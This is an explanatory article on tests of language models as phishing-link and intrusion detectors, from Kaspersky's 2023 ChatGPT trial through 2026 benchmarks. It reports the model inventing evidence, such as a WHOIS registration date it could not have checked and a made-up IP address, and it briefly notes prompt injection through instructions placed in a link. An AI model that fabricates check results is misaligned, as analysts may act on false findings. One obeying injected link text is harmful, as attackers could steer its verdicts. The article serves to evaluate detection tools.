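Some explanations cited evidence the model could not have seen, since it had only the text of the link and no access to the web. For one link, it described a lookup in WHOIS, the public record of who registered a domain, and reported that the domain was registered "very recently (2020-10-14)". The model had invented that date, which was also two and a half years old. Other answers described a page asking for login details, a layout that did not match eBay's, a missing privacy policy and an invalid security certificate.

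In another case the model contradicted the link itself, claiming that a site used "http" when the address began with "https". It also called a domain's apparent registration in Korea a red flag. (Kaspersky's *ChatGPT phishing fantasies* (2023), the press release about the test, changed this to North Korea.)

An invented WHOIS record is more dangerous than a vague reason because an analyst might take it for the result of a check. Tushkanov admitted that he picked both the impressive explanations and the absurd ones by hand. He did not count how many explanations contained false statements, so the test gives no hallucination rate.

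To get a broader view without reading thousands of explanations, he split them into sentences and used a language-processing model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. He then plotted the sentences so that similar ones lay close together, and used a clustering program to find the dense groups. Some groups were filler, such as advice not to click or the phrase "This is a common tactic". Another group contained statements about HTTPS and certificates, most of which he judged to be hallucinations.

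Other groups described real signs of phishing:

- a company's name in the path or subdomain of an unrelated domain
- words that suggest urgency or security
- lookalike characters
- an email address among the link's parameters
- strings that look automatically generated
- hosting on free dynamic DNS services, or on IPFS, a distributed file-sharing network

Tushkanov took this as evidence that the model had learned the signs of phishing from its training text and could apply them to particular links. The clusters are better evidence that it had learned the signs than that it could apply them. They show which reasons the model often gave, but not whether those reasons were true of the links or whether it gave them less often for safe links. With a false positive rate of 23.2%, it must have produced hundreds of explanations of why a safe link was phishing.

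### An assistant that needs supervision

Tushkanov called the results amazing for a system that wasn't trained for the task, but not good enough for a detector. He compared the model's explanations and its naming of companies to the work of an intern-level phishing analyst: "it is good, but never leave it without supervision!"

He suggested that it could help human analysts by pointing out the suspicious parts of a link and the likely target. It could also provide rough labels for training an ordinary classifier, a method known as weak supervision. A classifier can learn from many imperfect labels if the errors are not too systematic. But the two prompts' false alarms overlapped almost completely, so a classifier trained this way might learn to repeat the model's consistent mistakes.

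Even a much better model would have replaced only part of Kaspersky's system. Tushkanov pointed out that people still have to create blocklist entries, test them, deliver them to customers and keep the service reliable. He also mentioned the risk of prompt injection. An attacker could put instructions to the model in the link, since the whole link goes into the prompt.

He named several changes that might have improved the results, but did not try them:

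- using a stronger model, such as GPT-4
- asking the model to reason before answering, or to criticize and revise its answer
- adding parts of the page's HTML code to the link
- adjusting the role description, the temperature and similar settings

Some of these were easy to try, such as moving the explanation ahead of the verdict, which would have meant swapping two fields in the prompt. NTT Security Japan soon tested the more demanding ones in a trial that used both GPT-4 and the content of the page, as Help Net Security's *ChatGPT shows promise in detecting phishing sites* described. Tushkanov objected that such improvements meant "abandoning the hope of a zero-shot AI that 'just works'". Most of them would still count as zero-shot, but they take time and testing.

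## How the results were received and what later tests found

### Press coverage in 2023

Dark Reading, a security news site, covered the February test in the week it appeared, together with trials by Cado Security and NCC Group. The article's writer, Robert Lemos, treated all three as evidence that ChatGPT could help defenders who allowed for its mistakes. The headline included the words "Hallucinates Only Occasionally", and the line below it included a warning that false positives were common. The warning was more accurate than the headline, since 17 of the scanner's 74 flags were wrong.

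Lemos also interviewed Chris Anley of NCC Group, who recommended such models to developers "more for inspiration than for absolutely correct, factual results" and repeated his warning about sending code to third parties. Both remarks concerned code review, not Kaspersky's scanner.

Kaspersky gave two rather different accounts of the May test. On Securelist, Tushkanov called the results amazing for an untrained system. The company's press release of 2 May was titled "ChatGPT phishing fantasies", and its first paragraph gave false positive rates "of up to 64 percent", the figure for the worse of the two prompts. The better prompt's rate, 23.2%, appeared further down. Kaspersky ended the release by recommending its own managed detection service, which uses machine learning to filter out routine events and passes the alarming ones to human analysts. Because Kaspersky sells detection, it had an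 interest in ChatGPT falling short, but it included both pairs of rates in the release and praised the model's ability to name the companies that phishing links imitated.

News outlets ran opposing headlines about these results. Help Net Security reported all four rates under the headline "ChatGPT shows promise in detecting phishing sites", but its article also covered a much more successful Japanese trial, which probably explains some of the optimism. In the Philippines, Inquirer Business ran the headline "ChatGPT rates poorly in spotting phishing tries". Its article closely followed the press release, but gave only the 64% figure and left out both detection rates. It also misstated Kaspersky's finding that ChatGPT could tell which company a link was imitating, reporting instead that the chatbot could point out threats "in several online portals", including Facebook and Google.

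### The same model with different safe links

The Japanese trial came from NTT Security Japan, whose researchers posted their first results in June 2023 and later revised them. In *Detecting Phishing Sites Using ChatGPT*, Koide, Fukushi and colleagues (2023) cited Kaspersky's phishing test as earlier work that had used only the link and a simple prompt. Their own system also reads the web page, but for comparison they gave GPT-3.5 (a version of gpt-3.5-turbo) and GPT-4 the link alone. This comparison comes close to repeating Kaspersky's test. Its prompt told the model to act as a security expert and asked for a verdict and a brand name in JSON.

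In a later test, GPT-3.5 caught 775 of 1,000 phishing sites (77.5%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 1,000 safe ones (1.1%). Kaspersky's phishing prompt had caught 87.2% of phishing links but wrongly flagged 23.2% of safe ones.

Koide and colleagues most likely got fewer false alarms because of the safe sites they chose. They took 236 from the home and login pages of brands that phishers imitate, and the other 764 from the 2,000 most popular domains on the web. The model's training data probably included text about nearly all of these. The prompt is a less likely cause, because the researchers counted a site as flagged if the model labeled either the site as phishing or its domain as suspicious, which should have produced more false alarms.

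A company that used gpt-3.5-turbo this way would get a false-positive rate that depended on how many obscure sites its employees visit, so it would not necessarily match Kaspersky's 23.2%. The NTT figure is probably too low for most companies, since people do not browse only famous sites.

In May, Tushkanov had suggested using a stronger model, among other improvements. In this trial, GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on links alone, catching 755 phishing sites with 12 false alarms.

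### Adding the page

Koide and colleagues' full system, ChatPhishDetector, opens the link in an automated browser and records the final address after any redirects, the page's HTML code and a screenshot, from which a separate program extracts the text. The system then prompts the model to look for manipulative content such as fake virus warnings, identify the brand, check whether the domain belongs to that brand, and only then give a verdict. The pages had a median of about 30,000 tokens of HTML, far too many for GPT-3.5's context window, so the system strips out styling and scripts and, if necessary, cuts material from the middle of the page.

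| Input | Model | Phishing sites caught | Safe sites flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link only | GPT-3.5 | 775 of 1,000 | 11 of 1,000 |
| Link only | GPT-4 | 755 of 1,000 | 12 of 1,000 |
| Link, HTML and screenshot text | GPT-3.5 | 867 of 1,000 | 15 of 1,000 |
| Link, HTML and screenshot text | GPT-4 | 984 of 1,000 | 17 of 1,000 |
| Link, HTML and screenshot image | GPT-4V | 991 of 995 | 13 of 999 |

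Adding the page content raised detection, especially for GPT-4, but did not reduce false alarms. It is impossible to say how much of the gain came from the content, because the longer prompt also made the model reason before answering, another change that Tushkanov had proposed but not tried.

GPT-4's 98.3% precision depends on a test set in which half the sites were phishing. If one site in 1,000 were phishing, only about one alarm in 18 would be real. That is still far better than one in 270 for Kaspersky's phishing prompt, though the NTT researchers' choice of safe sites helped GPT-4's result.

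Many of GPT-4's mistakes came from incomplete knowledge of who owns which domain. It flagged cloudflare.net because it associated the company with its ".com" address, and it flagged several banks with more than one domain for the same reason. GPT-3.5 accepted a fake OpenAI site because the domain contained "openai". The models also treated 2023 copyright notices as suspicious because their training data ended before that year. Koide and colleagues suggested giving the model a list of legitimate domains, which would keep it from flagging the domains on the list.

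GPT-4 took 18 seconds per site on average and cost 15 cents, whereas URLTran takes about a third of a millisecond per link. GPT-4 is fast enough for an analyst working through reported sites, but too slow for a browser to check every page before loading it.

*MemoPhishAgent* (2026) describes an agent (a program in which a language model chooses and uses tools) that checks a page and also follows its redirects and embedded links. If it classifies any of them as malicious, it labels the original link malicious too. This should catch phishing pages hidden behind a harmless-looking first page, but each extra page adds another chance of a false alarm. If errors were independent and GPT-4's false-alarm rate of 1.7% applied to each page, checking ten pages per link would wrongly flag about 16% of safe links.

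### When a model may answer "uncertain"

Ji and Kim gave newer models the link, HTML and screenshot of each of 19,131 phishing sites that were active in 2024. They tested only 243 safe sites, one for each brand. The models could also decline to decide, so the value of the results depends on what an operator does with the undecided cases.

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites called phishing | 93.9% | 90.5% |
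| Phishing sites called safe | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Phishing sites called uncertain | 5.2% | 6.7% |
| Safe sites called phishing | 2.9% (7 sites) | 6.2% (15 sites) |
| Safe sites called uncertain | 22.2% (54 sites) | 4.5% (11 sites) |

If an operator lets uncertain sites through, GPT-4.1 appears to catch more phishing sites and block fewer safe ones than Gemini. If the operator blocks them, GPT-4.1 catches 99% of phishing sites but also blocks a quarter of the safe ones, while Gemini catches 97% and blocks 11%. Sending uncertain sites to an analyst avoids both problems but creates a lot of work if most sites are safe.

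Rashid, Ranaweera and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are One-Shot URL Classifiers and Explainers*, had found the same problem when they gave models only links. When they allowed "uncertain" and "potentially phishing" as answers and counted both as phishing, the models gave those answers for many safe links with little-known domains. Accuracy was slightly higher when the models had to choose between "benign" and "phishing".

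Ji and Kim also compared the language models with two trained detectors that recognize brands from a page's appearance. The better detector caught only 43% of the phishing sites, even after the researchers extended its list of brands, but it wrongly flagged just three of the 243 safe sites. The language models were also better at naming brands. Given a screenshot, the commercial models correctly named the imitated company for 93% to 95% of phishing sites. Kaspersky's figure of "more than half" was for links alone, many of which contain no clue to a brand, so much of the difference comes from the screenshot.

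### Links alone, with newer models

Rashid and colleagues' main test is relevant to Kaspersky's comparison of ChatGPT with trained classifiers, which had made ChatGPT look very poor at the task. They took 1,000 links from each of three collections and scored models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which is 1 for a perfect detector. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.92. URLTran, a trained classifier, scored 0.99 when its training links came from the same collection as the test links, but between 0.67 and 0.93 when they came from a different one. GPT-4 Turbo beat URLTran in all six tests where the collections differed, and beat URLNet in five of the six.

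The published rates for URLNet and URLTran are better than many users would get from a classifier trained on someone else's links, so the gap between such classifiers and a zero-shot model is smaller than Kaspersky's comparison suggested. But the collections were roughly half phishing, and F1 on such data is a poor guide to performance when phishing is rare.

In a February 2026 study, Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested three models on 5,000 phishing and 5,000 safe links. The models had to answer with a single digit, so they could not reason first. The researchers tried the prompt without examples and with six labelled links. In their published table, "legitimate" is the class to detect. The rates below follow the usual convention, in which phishing is the class to detect.

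| Model | Detection, no examples | False positives, no examples | Detection, six examples | False positives, six examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.7% | 88.3% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.8% | 12.7% | 89.7% | 4.7% |
| Grok-3-Beta | 81.0% | 2.6% | 95.0% | 6.9% |

Without examples, all three models wrongly flagged far fewer safe links than gpt-3.5-turbo had in Kaspersky's test, and detected about as many phishing links or slightly fewer. Given the NTT result, the improvement may not be due entirely to the models. The safe links came from a public dataset, and the paper does not describe how varied they are.

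The six examples helped GPT-4o and Claude on both measures. With them, Grok caught more phishing but also raised more false alarms. Three years after Tushkanov's second prompt backfired, it was still hard to predict how changing the prompt would shift a model's threshold.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari also drew two smaller samples in which only 1% of the links were phishing. GPT-4o's scores imply that in one sample it caught eight of the ten phishing links and flagged 81 of the 990 safe ones, and that in the other it caught nine and flagged 64 safe ones. Grok did best, catching nine in each sample with 35 and 23 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in four was real. An analyst reviewing the flagged links might find that rate tolerable. The developers of all three models have since released stronger ones, so these results do not show how well the best models of late 2026 perform.

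A newer model is not always a better detector, however. *CyberCane* (2026) reports zero-shot tests on phishing emails, which contain more evidence than a bare link. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b detected 96.6% of them when the researchers allowed a false positive rate of 10%, but only 56.9% when they allowed 1%. Meta's older and smaller Llama 3.3 70B detected 83.7% with a false positive rate of 0.2%.

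### Traces on a computer

Within months of Sergeev's test, an academic paper, *ChatGPT for Digital Forensic Investigation*, described a similar one, in which researchers gave GPT-4 process lists and logs from computers on which they had staged attacks. GPT-4 recognized a password-guessing attack from the failed logins. But it missed a reverse shell, a process that gives an attacker a remote command line, until the researchers named the program involved. It also called a login key suspicious because someone had typed "hacker" in the comment field, which doesn't affect what the key does.

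In the same study, the researchers asked 100 times what type of record a particular network packet contained. GPT-4 gave the same wrong answer 80 times and two other wrong answers in the remaining 20. Repeating a question can therefore show that a model's answers vary, but not that a consistent answer is correct.

Language models can also miss traces that attackers have encrypted. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026) put an IP address into each of 336 JavaScript programs, disguised it in 12 ways, and asked five models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, to find it. Four of the models found it every time in the original programs and in the four disguised versions without encryption, even when the program's structure was scrambled. When the address was encrypted, all five failed almost completely,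 although the key and the decryption code were in the same file.

The models evidently recognized an address they could read or easily decode, but could not carry out the decryption themselves, which would have been much easier for an agent able to run the code. Some models made up an answer when they failed. One invented address, 192.168.17.101, appeared 206 times. It belongs to a range reserved for private networks, and an automated system that acted on it might have blocked a computer unconnected to the attack.

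### Intrusion detection with 2026 models

The closest modern equivalent of Sergeev's scan is the benchmark *HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, May 2026), which tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on nine sets of computer logs from staged intrusions. Six sets came from exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The developers of NodLink, an attack detection system, released the other three, which came from a simulated company network.

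HuntWithChatGPT had sent the model one record at a time. HIDBench lets the model see how records connect:

1. A program cuts out the period of the attack, plus an equally long period before and after it.
2. The model reads the command lines from that window and picks out the suspicious ones.
3. The program collects the processes, files and network connections linked to them.
4. The model reads this material, describes the attack and lists the key indicators of compromise.

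By default, HIDBench takes a majority vote over three runs. The vote mattered a great deal for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, whose single-run results were close to random. Claude Opus 4.6 was stable without it. Asking a model to criticize and revise its answer, which Tushkanov had suggested in 2023, helped GPT-5.2 but made Claude miss more.

Sun and colleagues published precision, false positive rates and a combined score, but no detection rates. For six of the nine sets, the underlying counts can be worked out from those scores:

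| Logs | Malicious items | Claude Opus 4.6: found | False alarms | GPT-5.2: found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA-E3 THEIA | 64 of 121,263 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| DARPA-E5 THEIA | 56 of 112,741 | 4 | 15 | 4 | 47 |
| DARPA-E5 TRACE | 3 of 61,892 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| NodLink HW17 | 16 of 481 | 7 | 3 | 13 | 10 |
| NodLink HW20 | 43 of 1,217 | 25 | 10 | 17 | 6 |
| NodLink WIN10 | 136 of 2,411 | 21 | 4 | 11 | 5 |

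The last row, from a Windows 10 computer, is the most similar to Sergeev's test. Claude's precision there was 84%, a little above HuntWithChatGPT's 77%, but it found only 15% of the malicious items. Nobody counted how many Sergeev's scanner missed, so it may have missed a similar share or far less.

The low counts make the models look somewhat worse than they are. The prompt asked for key indicators, not a complete list, and one real lead may be enough for an investigator to uncover the rest of an attack. But the benchmark also gave the models a large advantage by using only logs from around the time of known attacks, since a defender monitoring a network does not know when an attack will happen.

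Results also depended on the logs. Averaged over the nine models, precision was about 83% on the three older DARPA sets and about 15% on the three newer ones, which contain more background noise. The paper's text gives 61% for the newer sets, but its full table of results does not support that figure. Two intrusion detectors trained on attack-free logs from the same machines also did worse on the newer sets, with precision falling from 66% to 43% for one and from 85% to 12% for the other. Because of that training, their figures are not directly comparable with those of the nine models.

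Sun and colleagues concluded that language models are better suited to triage and investigation than to serving as the main detector. This is much more consistent with Sergeev's proposal to run a model alongside existing detection rules than with his proposal to use one at companies without well-developed monitoring.
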